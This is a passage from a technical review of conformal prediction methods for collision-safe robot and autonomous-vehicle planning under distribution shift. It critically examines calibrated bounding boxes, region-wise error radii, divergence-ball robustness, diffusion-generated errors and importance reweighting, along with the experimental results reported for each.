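The safety claim for the whole system requires a planner that keeps the robot within space already identified as free. The planner treats any area the camera hasn't covered as unknown, and it rejects moves that would leave a collision unavoidable. Combined with the calibrated boxes, this planner keeps the robot free of collisions in at least 85% of rooms.

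The probability is over rooms, not trips, so a household robot whose home is among the unlucky 15% has no guarantee and may hit the same chair every day. The method also still assumes exchangeability, now across rooms. A delivery robot that chooses which rooms to enter can still shift the data, as the car did by choosing a route with more crossings.

Enlarged boxes take up a lot of floor space, so the robot combines views from different places. It treats as occupied only the space inside the enlarged boxes of every view so far, and treats the rest of what it has seen as free. If each view's boxes contain the chair, so does their intersection. But if one view's boxes miss part of the chair, that part disappears from the map permanently, because later views can only remove more space. This filter is safe only because the guarantee covers all views at once.

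### Simulated rooms and real ones

In simulation, Mei and colleagues placed one to five chairs in a room of 8 by 8 metres and had the robot navigate to a goal about 7 metres away. Calibration with α = 0.15 gave an enlargement of 0.75 metres, which fell to 0.65 metres when they fine-tuned the network on another 100 rooms before calibrating. A baseline that applied conformal prediction to the error averaged over rooms and states gave an enlargement of 0.05 metres.

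Neither version of the method had a collision in 100 new rooms, though the robot reached the goal slightly less often than with the baselines. In a harder test, with a single chair directly between the robot and the goal, the averaged calibration and the unmodified network both fell short of the 85% safety target. The averaged calibration also missed more obstacles than allowed at every α tested.

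That last comparison exaggerates the role of distribution shift. The averaged calibration guarantees that at most 15% of views are wrong, while the test counts a run as a failure if any view in it is wrong. Even a robot that visited states in the same proportions as the calibration data would often fail this test. If errors were independent and occurred at the 15% rate, 96% of runs with 20 views would include at least one wrong view. A fairer baseline would calibrate on the largest error along the path of some reference planner, as the methods in earlier sections do. An additional experiment in the appendix tests the effect of the shift more directly. When Mei and colleagues increased the shift, the baseline collided more often and their own method did not.

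On the real robot, the enlargement was 0.73 metres, also calibrated in simulation, and the baseline's was 0.02 metres. Across 30 arrangements of chairs, the calibrated robot stayed safe in 90% of trials. The baseline missed part of an obstacle in every trial and collided in half of them. In a second set of 15 arrangements, the average speed was raised from about 0.4 to 1.5 metres per second. The calibrated robot collided in 20% of these trials and reached the goal in 53.3%, while the baseline collided in 66.7% and reached the goal in 33.3%.

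These trials are good evidence that 2 centimetres is far too little, but they can't confirm the 85% guarantee. Three collisions in 30 trials are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 24%, at 95% confidence. The 20% rate in the fast trials is three collisions in 15. If the true rate were 15%, three or more collisions would happen about 40% of the time. The real rooms also held more chairs than the calibration rooms (four to eight in the slower trials), and some had deliberately narrow paths or hidden goals. They were not drawn from the calibration distribution, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

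At least one of the three collisions in the slower trials seems unrelated to the boxes. Mei and colleagues report 93.3% fewer misdetections than the baseline, which had one in every trial, so only two of their trials had misdetections. The other half of the composite claim assumes that the robot moves as its planner predicts, and that assumption probably failed. The planner's model of how the robot walks was itself estimated from data.

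### What the worst case leaves out

Checking every state in a room is impossible, so Mei and colleagues calibrate on a fixed set of 400 sampled states, on average one for each 0.16 square metres of floor. The planner must build its paths from the same set, which is why they need a sampling-based planner. However, a walking robot rarely stands exactly on a sampled state, and the calibration doesn't cover the views in between. A Lipschitz margin like the one for errors between two sensor readings would cover them if the detector's output changed gradually with viewpoint, but a bounding box can vanish between two neighbouring viewpoints.

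Sampling states more densely helps, but it can raise the maximum and never lower it. With 812 states and chairs turned at random angles, the enlargement rose from 0.75 to 1.10 metres. Part of that increase comes from the angles, since the boxes can't rotate with the chairs. A chair half a metre wide then blocks 2.7 metres of floor, and the robot often gets stuck.

The worst viewpoint determines a room's score, even if no sensible planner would send the robot there. The filter recovers some of the space, mostly by deleting false boxes and areas where the views differ. If every view produced the same correct box, the full enlargement would remain. In the real rooms, a passage about 1.8 metres wide between chairs left the robot roughly 0.4 metres.

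Mei and colleagues got a larger improvement by replacing the boxes with NU-MCC, a network that estimates how far each point in space is from the nearest surface. A point counts as occupied if its estimated distance is below a calibrated threshold, so the occupied area follows the shape of the chair. In the rooms with rotated chairs, this raised the rate of reaching the goal by 46% according to their summary (their results section gives 40%), again without a collision.

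The harder limit is that the obstacles must stand still. The method works because the room fixes the error at every state before the robot moves. Mei and colleagues can include sensor noise by treating the noise at each state as part of the randomly drawn room. The same approach would work for a person who walks through the room and ignores the robot, if time counts as part of the state. It fails for a person who reacts to the robot, because the error at a given place and time then depends on what the robot did earlier. The maximum would have to cover everything the robot could have done, and nobody can observe how the same person would respond to all of it.

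### Driving past pedestrians, region by region

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*, calibrate prediction errors for a car driving among pedestrians who react to it. Their predictor's input X consists of the car's state, the pedestrian's state and the controls the car plans to apply over the next ten steps (one second). They divide the possible inputs into regions and compute a separate error radius for each region and each step ahead.

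The method assumes that the distribution of the error for a given input does not depend on the policy. It also assumes that this distribution changes only gradually within a region R, meaning that the total variation distance between the error distributions for any two inputs x and x′ in R is at most L_R‖x − x′‖.

The bound follows in a few lines. Fix a region of diameter Δ and a radius r, and let c(x) be the probability that the error is at most r when the input is x. For any two inputs in the region,

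|c(x) − c(x′)| ≤ L_R‖x − x′‖ ≤ L_R·Δ.

Coverage on the calibration data is an average of c over the inputs the old policy visited there. No input in the region can fall short of that average by more than L_R·Δ. So if the calibration uses the level 1 − α + L_R·Δ instead of 1 − α, then, apart from sampling error,

c(x) ≥ (1 − α + L_R·Δ) − L_R·Δ = 1 − α.

For example, with α = 0.15 and L_R·Δ = 0.05, the engineers calibrate at 90% to guarantee 85%. If L_R·Δ reaches α, no finite radius is large enough.

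Wang and colleagues state the theorem for coverage averaged over the inputs that the new policy visits in the region. The same two assumptions also give coverage at each input separately. This stronger guarantee is more useful because an optimizing planner tends to select inputs where the tube is too small.

The limit on how fast the error distribution may change is easier to defend than the assumption behind the margins for policy changes, which required each person's path to move only slightly. Suppose each person crosses if the gap in traffic exceeds their own minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly between two and four seconds. If the car shortens the gap by 0.1 seconds, 5% of people may change their minds and move quite differently, but the error distribution changes by at most 0.05 in total variation.

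If nearly everyone has the same minimum, the distribution jumps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for places where a pedestrian abruptly switches from yielding to crossing. They suggest using the largest local constant everywhere, or a different constant in each region. Neither helps at a true discontinuity, because no finite constant exists there and smaller regions don't reduce the jump. The engineers would have to draw a region border exactly where people switch.

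### Planning when the radius depends on the plan

The planned controls are part of the input, so changing the plan can change the region and, with it, the radius. The planner's constraint therefore jumps as the plan changes, which standard solvers can't handle. Wang and colleagues split the problem into two loops.

The inner loop holds the radii fixed and uses sequential convex programming. It replaces the curved constraints with linear approximations around the current plan, solves the resulting convex problem without moving far from that plan, and repeats. This finds a plan that small changes can't improve, though not necessarily the best one.

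The outer loop looks up the new plan's region and checks the plan against that region's radii. If the plan fails, the car falls back on the previous plan. If it passes and none of the radii has shrunk, the algorithm stops, because a plan that was optimal under looser constraints and still satisfies the tighter ones remains optimal. Otherwise the inner loop runs again with the new radii, and the process repeats until the cost stops falling by more than a set tolerance. The loop must end, because the cost can't keep falling by more than the tolerance forever.

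The car therefore accepts a plan only if the plan stays clear of its own tube, so the plan and the tube depend on each other. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues needed a search or a formula to handle this circularity, but here a table of radii is enough, provided the first plan is safe.

### Two hundred simulated crossings

The test road is 50 metres long and has a crosswalk, and the car may drive at up to 15 metres per second. The simulated pedestrians follow a social force model, which pushes each person towards a destination and away from the car. Other researchers had checked this model against real trajectories. Wang and colleagues calibrated with 200,000 samples, set α = 0.15 and required a clearance of 2 metres. They compared their controller with an artificial potential field, which steers as if obstacles repelled the car, and with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its radii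 during the drive. The table shows the share of 200 runs that succeeded and the average speed in metres per second.

| Pedestrians | Potential field | Adaptive conformal | Region-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.5% (2.83) | 97.0% (9.64) | 99.5% (12.52) |
| 5 | 68.0% (4.50) | 92.5% (7.04) | 99.5% (8.39) |
| 9 | 70.0% (3.62) | 93.5% (6.40) | 100.0% (7.43) |

With a single pedestrian, the region-wise controller failed once and the adaptive method six times, a difference that could be luck. With five pedestrians, the counts were one and 15, and that difference is too large to be luck. In a second set of tests, with wind resistance added to the car's dynamics, both methods succeeded in every run and the region-wise controller was again faster. The adaptive method was also at a disadvantage because it was designed for convex problems and Wang and colleagues had to run it with a general-purpose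 solver.

The guarantee explains very little of the 99.5%. It allows the car to come too close with probability 15% at each time step. At 12.5 metres per second, the drive takes about 40 steps, so the guarantee permits an average of six violations per run. The results must be good mostly because the misses were harmless.

Computing a plan took 105 to 117 milliseconds on average in the runs in the table, slightly longer than the 100 milliseconds between control steps. A separate timing test gave 189 to 226 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues consider around 100 milliseconds adequate for a high-level planner that leaves steering to a faster controller.

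Their tests of the method's settings are more informative about the shift. With L_R = 0, which is ordinary conformal prediction in each region, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. Raising L_R widened the tubes and reduced collisions to 0.3% of runs. When they merged regions instead, the plentiful data from speeds of 7 to 8 metres per second outweighed the scarce data from 14 to 15, so the tube at high speed became too narrow and collisions increased. Open-road data masked the crossings in the same way.

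Collisions increased with larger regions, although the theorem implies that larger regions should not be dangerous because a larger Δ raises the calibration level to compensate. This suggests that the L_R in this test was below the true constant, or that L_R·Δ had exceeded α. Wang and colleagues propose estimating L_R from data or deriving it from physical limits. In the experiments, L_R acts more like a safety factor that one raises until the collisions stop.

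### When the same state hides different people

Everything so far assumes that a given input has the same error distribution under every policy. Suppose that, for one spot and one plan, the tube covers 99% of people who have noticed the car and 60% of people who haven't. Under the old policy, the car approached slowly and 90% of people had noticed it, so coverage was 95.1%. Under a new policy, the car arrives faster and only half have noticed it, so coverage is 79.5%. The example of the open road and the crossings had the same numbers, but here a finer partition can't help because the input doesn't record who has noticed the car.

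Walking speed could cause the same problem. In the social force model, forces change a pedestrian's velocity, so the next position depends on both the current position and the current velocity. If the pedestrian's state contains only position, the predictor receives the same input for a walking pedestrian and a stopped one in the same place, and the car's earlier driving influences which of the two it meets.

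Other agents may also respond to what they expect the car to do. Wang and colleagues partly account for this by including the next second of planned controls in the input. But the vehicles in Binny and Dixit's simulations predict each other's movements from past motion, so they leave more room for a car that has been weaving than for one that has been driving straight, even if both now have the same position and plan.

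Calibration can also fail because the recorded drivers were reacting to pedestrians. If a driver braked because a pedestrian had just stepped out, then low speeds in the recording are a sign that somebody stepped out. When the planner considers braking, it feeds the predictor the same low speeds even though nobody has stepped out, so the errors differ for the same input. This problem goes away if the data come from cars whose speed over the predicted second did not respond to the pedestrian, for example because the engineers chose it at random.

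Engineers can test the assumption by running two policies and comparing their errors in the same region. If the two error distributions differ by clearly more than L_R·Δ, one of the assumptions is false. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a third policy may reveal a difference that the first two did not.

The natural remedy is to add more to the input, such as velocity, gaze or the last few seconds of driving, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. One coordinate for the car's position, two for the pedestrian's and nine planned speeds make 12 dimensions. Dividing each into three ranges gives 531,441 regions, more than the 200,000 calibration samples. Dividing each in half gives 4,096 regions with about 49 samples each, but each region spans 7.5 metres per second in each of the nine speeds. Its diameter is therefore at least 22.5, and L_R·Δ stays below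 0.15 only if the error distribution changes by less than 0.7 percentage points per metre per second.

The 2025 preprint and the journal version both mention "scalability challenges" when they extend the method to several pedestrians, but neither offers a way to avoid the growth in dimension. The speed ranges in their tests suggest a much coarser partition than the full input space would require. If a variable is left out of the partition, each region covers that variable's whole range, so the variable still affects the bound.

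Samples are also never spread evenly across regions. A new policy tends to enter regions that the old one rarely visited, and a region with too few samples has an infinite radius, so the planner must stay out of it. This is safe but confines the car to situations it has already driven through. A finite radius at the 90% level requires at least nine samples. Adding just the pedestrian's velocity to the 12 dimensions, with each of its two components also split in half, would give 16,384 regions with about 12 samples each on average.

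## Planning when the shift is assumed to stay inside a divergence ball

Calibrating each region separately leaves too little data per region as the number of regions grows. A designer can instead limit the overall shift by assuming that the deployment distribution lies within a distance ρ, called the budget, of the calibration distribution. The designer then chooses a prediction radius that works for every distribution in that ball. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2024) developed this method, robust conformal prediction, in *Robust Validation*, and *When Environments Shift* restates their result for planners.

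### The worst-case quantile

Let P be the distribution of the score in calibration and Q its distribution at deployment. An f-divergence compares them through the ratio dQ/dP, the factor by which Q raises or lowers the probability of each outcome:

D_f(Q‖P) = the average under P of f(dQ/dP),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

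Fix a radius, and let c be its coverage under P and z its coverage under Q. Merging all outcomes into two, inside the region and outside it, can't increase an f-divergence. So if D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, then

c·f(z/c) + (1−c)·f((1−z)/(1−c)) ≤ ρ.

Let g(c) be the smallest z that satisfies this inequality. Coverage at deployment is at least g(c), so the designer finds the lowest level c with g(c) ≥ 1−α and runs ordinary conformal prediction calibrated at c instead of 1−α.

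The bound is also tight. If z = g(c), multiplying every probability inside the region by z/c and every probability outside it by (1−z)/(1−c) gives a distribution for which the bound holds with equality.

For total variation, the left side of the inequality is |z − c|, so g(c) = c − ρ and the corrected level is 1 − α + ρ. If α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the controller must be calibrated at 95%. If ρ rises to 0.1, the level reaches 100%, and the region becomes infinite because no finite data set is enough to calibrate at that level.

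For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the designer has to solve

z ln(z/c) + (1−z) ln((1−z)/(1−c)) = ρ

for c, with z = 0.9. A budget of 0.05 gives c ≈ 0.969. The table lists the levels needed for 90% coverage.

| Budget ρ | Total variation | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 96.9% |
| 0.1 | infinite region | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | infinite region | 99.45% |
| 0.5 | infinite region | 99.97% |

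The same budget allows different shifts in the two columns. A total-variation ball with a budget of 0.1 contains distributions that give 10% of runs an arbitrarily large error. The Kullback–Leibler ball excludes them, because the divergence is infinite if Q gives any probability to an outcome that P rules out. The corrected level for the Kullback–Leibler ball therefore never reaches 100%, but the number of calibration runs needed for a finite prediction radius grows exponentially with the budget. At ρ = 0.5, it is about 3,800.

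As with total variation, the data-processing inequality ensures that any f-divergence between the scores is at most the one between the trajectories, so a budget on whole trajectories also holds for the scores. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, recommends setting the budget on the scores directly. The divergence between scores is much easier to estimate because scores are single numbers, and it is often smaller. For example, if pedestrians move to the other pavement but walk just as predictably, the distribution of scores stays the same even though the trajectories change completely.

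### When everyone moves a little

To find a budget for agents that react to the car, one can measure the reaction itself. Lindemann and colleagues suggest in their survey splitting the agents' motion into two parts:

yₜ₊₁ = φ(yₜ, νₜ) + ψ(yₜ, xₜ).

Here φ describes how people move on their own, and the interaction term ψ describes how the car's position xₜ affects them, for example through a repulsive force. The calibration data come from φ alone, and the deployment data come from both. According to the paper, ψ should be small when the car keeps a generous distance. The paper also cites a bound in which the loss of coverage grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two trajectory distributions, and proposes robust conformal prediction to compensate for this loss.

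The survey doesn't work out a budget, but a simple case shows the scale. Suppose φ adds independent Gaussian noise to the person's position at each step and ψ adds the same small push every time. The divergence between the trajectory distributions is then

½ (displacement / spread)²,

where the displacement is the total push by the end of the run and the spread is the standard deviation of the final position. In the simulated crossing of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the spread was about 11 centimetres. With that spread, a budget of 0.05 allows a displacement of only 3.5 centimetres. A displacement of 25 centimetres, about the size of the shift in their study, needs a budget of 2.6. For 90% coverage, a finite radius would then take roughly four trillion calibration runs, although simply adding 25 centimetres to the old radius would do.

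An f-divergence compares the probabilities of outcomes but ignores the distance between them. If the new policy leads to states that never occurred in calibration, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trajectory distributions is infinite. The divergence between the score distributions may still be finite, unless the new states produce errors larger than any that were possible before. Prashar calls the need for overlapping distributions a major limitation and suggests using Wasserstein distances instead.

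Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) use a ball that takes distance into account, in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy–Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. It has two parameters, a margin m and a fraction p. A distribution Q belongs to the ball if one can pair draws from P with draws from Q so that at most a fraction p of the pairs differ by more than m. The radius that covers the whole ball is

r = (the (1−α+p)-quantile of the calibration scores) + m.

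The proof is the earlier pairing argument for the Wasserstein distance, with p as the share of pairs that differ by more than m. With N calibration runs, the exact result raises the level by about another 2/N.

This is the total-variation ball when m = 0. When p = 0, every score moves by at most m, and the ball is an ∞-Wasserstein ball. Setting p = W₁/m also covers an ordinary Wasserstein budget of W₁.

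The two parameters match how pedestrians react. When the car's plan changes a little, most people shift slightly, but a few cross instead of waiting and end up metres away. With α = 0.1, a designer who expects 4% of people to change their minds and everyone else's score to move by at most 25 centimetres would use the 94% quantile of the calibration scores and add 25 centimetres. A Kullback–Leibler ball would have to be very large to include this reaction.

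However, a ball that can include unvisited states doesn't determine how large m is there. Calibration data contain no errors from those states either, so the designer has to get m from another source.

### Generating errors for the current traffic

A divergence ball can be smaller if it is centered on data that already resemble deployment. In *When Environments Shift* (Learning for Dynamics and Control conference proceedings, June 2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues generate such data with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data.

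The method assumes that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, indicates which distribution the car faces. The diffusion model learns from several traffic conditions how prediction errors depend on this quantity. On the road, the car measures the quantity, the model generates errors for the measured value, and the planner calibrates on them. The ball then only has to cover the difference between generated and real errors. The model could also generate whole trajectories, but this takes longer, so the experiments generate errors instead.

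Rahaman and colleagues estimate the remaining difference in two ways. If they have a few real runs of the car from the current conditions, they compare the real scores with the generated ones to estimate the ∞-Wasserstein distance. For conditions without data, they pool runs from the most similar conditions. In the second way, they measure how well the model removes noise from held-out real errors, and a theorem converts this into a bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square difference within a pair under the best pairing.

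The second estimate is of the root-mean-square difference (W₂), but their tests use it in the correction as a bound on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the largest difference within a pair. W₂ can be small even if a few errors differ greatly. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball would fix this, because at most a fraction (W₂/m)² of pairs differ by more than m. If W₂ is 2 centimetres, for example, a margin of 10 centimetres requires raising the calibration level by 4 percentage points. The bound also contains a Lipschitz constant of the network, which they estimate as the steepest slope among sampled pairs. This can only underestimate the true constant.

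The model can also be wrong about the largest error, which is the score, even if it is right about each error individually. As the equations describe it, the model draws the error for each time step and agent separately, but errors in a real run depend on one another. The resulting mistake is probably on the safe side, because separate draws overstate the maximum if errors tend to rise and fall together.

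The method's test used the ORCA simulator, where a car drives along a two-lane corridor with two other agents, one of them coming towards it in its own lane. Across ten test environments, the agents' destinations move progressively sideways and the agents go slightly faster. Five of the environments supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five were held out. The observable quantity was the agents' average sideways speed during a short initial period. All ten sets of destinations lie outside the range in the original calibration data, so a Kullback–Leibler ball around the original trajectories would probably have been useless.

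The experiment compared four planners with a coverage target of 90%. Two had no correction, one using the original calibration data and the other using generated errors. The other two used generated errors with the two corrections. When the planners had to follow their initial plans for the whole run, the one using the original data often violated the safety constraint, and the uncorrected one using generated errors sometimes did. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor. Both corrected planners reached 90% coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments.

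The most informative comparison is between the second planner and the corrected ones, which indicates that even data generated for the right conditions need some margin. Planning alone takes about 42 milliseconds per step, but generating 500 to 1,000 samples raises this to as much as half a second. Because the control step is an eighth of a second, the car would have to generate the samples in advance.

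The experimenters created the shift themselves by moving the destinations and changing the speeds, so the experiment doesn't test a policy-induced shift. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by agents' responses to the car for future work, but their approach suggests a way to handle them. If the diffusion model took the planner's radius r as its observable quantity, it would generate scores for the policy π(r), and the quantile of those scores would estimate the loop map T(r). But training the model would first require running the car with many different radii.

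### Estimating the reaction while driving

Mayank Prashar addressed the reaction itself in his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, which he defended in August 2024. Its appendix contains a paper version with Javier Alonso-Mora and Lars Lindemann. Prashar assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the other drivers' behaviour and the calibration data stays below a budget that depends on where the car is. At each control step, the planner does the following for every nearby vehicle:

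1. It compares the vehicle's recent positions with the earlier predictions and flags the vehicle as an outlier if the error exceeds a threshold.
2. If it flags the vehicle, it computes a budget from the distance between the vehicle and the car.
3. It raises the calibration level to match the budget and enlarges that vehicle's region. Other vehicles keep the ordinary one.

The threshold in step 1 is a "Huber quantile", which minimizes a loss that gives large errors less weight than usual. Prashar introduced it because the ordinary quantile flagged only 17% of cases in recorded traffic, not the 20% he expected. The Huber quantile flagged 21%. He attributes the ordinary quantile's shortfall partly to rare, difficult scenes that inflate the threshold. This explanation is doubtful, since an ordinary quantile depends on how many errors exceed it, not on how large they are. His other explanation,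 that errors in old predictions are an imperfect substitute for errors in current ones, seems more likely. The Huber quantile only affects detection and adds nothing to the coverage guarantee.

Step 2 is the weak point. The car can't observe the error distribution under interaction, so Prashar assumes that closeness multiplies every error by

1 / (1 − γ·exp(−d²/2h²)),

where d is the distance between the vehicles, γ = 0.2 and h = 8. The factor is 1.25 at zero distance and approaches 1 far away. The planner applies it to the calibration errors and estimates the divergence between the scaled and the original errors.

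If this formula were correct, the planner wouldn't need a ball. When every error grows by 25%, so does every quantile, and widening the region by 25% corrects for the shift exactly. Converting the growth into a Kullback–Leibler divergence discards this information. For exponentially distributed scores and 80% coverage, the resulting ball would widen the region by 32%. If the formula is wrong, the budget is wrong too, and the coverage guarantee no longer applies.

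The outlier test also delays the correction, because the planner widens a region only after a vehicle has behaved unexpectedly. During the first unexpected manoeuvre, the planner is still using the ordinary region.

Prashar tested the planner in BITS, a traffic simulator whose vehicles imitate recorded human drivers. He varied the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20% and added new vehicles around the car every four seconds. The coverage target was 80%. He compared two versions of his planner with one that makes no correction and one that always calibrates at 99%.

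| Planner | Coverage | Average region size | Average minimum distance | Time in collision or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70% | 0.50 m | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Correction, ordinary quantile | 78% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 19.3% |
| Correction, Huber quantile | 77% | 0.52 m | 0.39 m | 16% |
| Always at 99% | 93% | 0.73 m | 0.43 m | 24% |

The correction recovered most of the lost coverage while barely enlarging the average region, but coverage stayed below 80% with or without it. The planner with the widest regions had the best coverage but failed most often, and Prashar observed that it often left the road because the regions on both sides blocked every path. All four planners could violate the safety constraint when necessary, and the reported violation rates were between 20% and 28%. So the second half of the composite claim, that the planner finds a route clear of the regions,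 often failed as well.

The coverage figures also provide a check on the budget, because the inequality behind the worst-case quantile also gives the smallest divergence that could explain a drop in coverage. If coverage would have been 80% without a shift and fell to 70%, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the score distributions must have been at least 0.028. A fall from 99% to 93% requires at least 0.078. For exponentially distributed scores, Prashar's formula gives a budget of at most about 0.027. The budget was therefore probably too small, although the scores may follow a different distribution.

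It is unclear how much of the shift came from reactions to the car, because the random speed changes and the added vehicles would have increased the prediction errors even if nobody had reacted to it.

### A ball that has to contain its own consequences

In a closed loop, a larger budget gives a larger radius, the larger radius changes the policy, and the new policy changes the divergence. Let Δ(r) be the divergence between the calibration scores and the scores under π(r), and let q(ρ) be the worst-case quantile for budget ρ. A planner that uses the radius q(ρ) has the promised coverage if

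ρ ≥ Δ(q(ρ)).

Suppose the calibration runs used a radius of 0.5 metres and produced scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. With α = 0.1, ordinary calibration gives a radius of 0.9 metres, and a total-variation budget ρ raises it to 0.9 + ρ. Suppose also that the total variation distance grows by 0.1 for each metre the radius moves away from 0.5. An engineer who measures the shift at a radius of 0.9 finds a distance of 0.04 and sets ρ to 0.04. But this raises the radius to 0.94 and the distance to 0.044, which slightly exceeds the budget. A budget of 0.045 is enough.

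If the distance grows by 0.3 per metre instead, the budget must satisfy ρ ≥ 0.3 × (0.4 + ρ), so ρ must be at least 0.17. This exceeds α, so the ball gives no finite radius.

A fixed ball avoids the circularity only if it covers every policy the planner may return, including its fallback plans. The budget ρ must therefore be at least the largest Δ(r) over all permitted radii r. Then T(r) ≤ q(ρ) for every permitted r, and a single calibration is enough, as it was for the robot that calibrated on the worst viewpoint in a room. The drawback is also similar, because the policy that causes the largest shift determines the radius even if the planner never chooses it. Restricting the planner to policies close to the calibrated one shrinks the ball, and a margin tied to the size of the policy change does this one step at a time.

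An estimated budget may be too low, so the designer must subtract the chance of that from the confidence in the safety claim, as with an estimated β_T. Prashar's estimator comes with no bound on this chance. It is unbiased and accurate in the limit of infinite data, but an unbiased estimate can easily be too low about half the time. Without further assumptions, no finite sample can give an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence or the ∞-Wasserstein distance, because an outcome too rare to appear in the sample can make either one arbitrarily large.

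The largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions is easier to bound, and bounding it is enough to protect coverage. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues describes the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample's distribution function can be from the true one. With 1,000 runs from each policy and 99% confidence overall, the allowance for sampling error is about 0.05 per policy, or 0.10 in total. For α = 0.1, the region would then be infinite even if the two policies were identical.

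The 1,000 runs from the new policy could instead calibrate the radius directly. Even with the cautious Hoeffding correction, the level would be about 95%, which gives a finite radius without a divergence ball. A ball is therefore useful mainly when its budget doesn't depend on data from the policy in question, for instance because a physical limit on people's reactions holds for every policy the planner can choose.

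## Reweighting old trajectories by the likelihood of the new policy

Engineers know how the old and new policies choose actions, even though they may not know how people will react to the new one. If both policies choose at random with known probabilities, runs of the old policy are enough to estimate how the new one would perform. Each run is weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so a run that the new policy would produce twice as often counts double. Engineers can then use data recorded with radius r to estimate the loop map T(r′) for a radius r′ that no car has used yet.

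### A quantile with weights

The statistical tool comes from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, the probability density of an input x under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. For a new case with input x and N calibration cases with inputs X₁, …, X_N, add up all the weights:

W = w(X₁) + … + w(X_N) + w(x).

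The score of calibration case i gets the share w(Xᵢ)/W. The new case's score is still unknown, so we assign its share, w(x)/W, to an infinite score. The radius r is the smallest value for which the shares of all scores up to r add up to at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rank rule.

The proof also resembles the ordinary one. Suppose you see the N+1 cases but don't know which one is new. If all came from the same distribution, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Under the shift, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to w(Xᵢ), because treating it as new replaces its density under the old distribution with its density under the new one. The new score is therefore at or below the weighted (1−α)-quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

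Crossings make up 10% of the car's recorded cases and 50% of its new route, so a crossing gets weight 5 and a stretch of open road gets 5/9. With 100 recorded cases, ten of them crossings, the weights add up to 100. A new case at a crossing adds 5, so the infinite score assigned to it gets 5/105, or 4.8%, of the total weight. This is just under the 5% allowed for 95% coverage, so the radius is the largest recorded score. If only eight of the 100 cases had been crossings, the share would be 5.2% and the radius would be infinite.

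Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. They created the shift by resampling the test data, so they knew the true weights. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered an average of 82.2% of the shifted data, and the weighted version covered 90.8%. Weighting made coverage vary more from split to split, because a few heavily weighted cases largely determined the radius.

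### Why the pedestrians cancel

Now let each case be a whole encounter between the car and a pedestrian. Let hₜ be everything that has happened up to time t, and let uₜ be the control the car chooses. Under policy π, the probability density of a trajectory is

p(start) × the product over t of π(uₜ | hₜ) · P(what happens next | hₜ, uₜ).

The factor P contains everything the engineers don't know, including how the pedestrian reacts. The density under a new policy π′ has the same factors P, so they cancel in the ratio:

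w = the product over t of π′(uₜ | hₜ) / π(uₜ | hₜ).

Suppose the old policy yields to a pedestrian 80% of the time and the new one 50%. Recorded encounters in which the car yielded get weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the others get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Pedestrians behave very differently in the two groups, but the recordings already include both reactions, and the new policy changes only how often each occurs.

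Reweighting removes two obstacles from earlier sections. Pedestrians can switch abruptly from crossing to waiting, because the argument uses no Lipschitz constant. The recording also doesn't need to show who has noticed the car. Pedestrians' attention is part of P, and it cancels as long as neither policy uses information that the recording lacks.

The cancellation requires the car to choose its controls at random, with probabilities the engineers know. Recordings of human drivers usually don't meet these conditions, because nobody knows a driver's probabilities, and the driver may have braked on seeing something the sensors missed.

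The old policy must also give some probability to every action the new one might take, a condition called overlap, because reweighting cannot make up for actions that never occurred in the old data.

Finally, people must respond only to what has happened, not to the policy itself. A pedestrian who reacts to the car's speed meets this condition. The condition fails when pedestrians have learned that a certain kind of car always stops, and it also fails for Binny and Dixit's three vehicles, which all recalibrate at once.

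### The price of fifty steps

Unequal weights waste data. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size,

N̂ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The weights average 1 under the old policy, so for large N the effective sample size is roughly N divided by the average squared weight. A trajectory's weight is the product of the likelihood ratios at each step. If the squared ratio at each step averages m regardless of the earlier steps, the squared weight after T steps averages m^T.

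Suppose the car's speed command is normally distributed and the new policy shifts its mean by d standard deviations. Then m = exp(d²). The table shows the effect over 50 steps.

| Average squared ratio per step | Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Sample divided by | Effective runs left of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 6,080 |
| 1.05 | 0.22 | 11.5 | 872 |
| 1.10 | 0.31 | 117 | 85 |
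| 1.20 | 0.43 | 9,100 | about 1 |

Noise of 0.5 m/s in every 0.1-second step makes the car's position wander by about 35 centimetres over five seconds. This noise lets the engineers evaluate a policy that drives 0.11 m/s faster, which puts the car about 55 centimetres further along, but they need 11.5 times as much data. A change of 0.21 m/s leaves the reweighting with practically no data. By comparison, the formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues required a margin of 1.9 metres for a change of 0.01 m/s.

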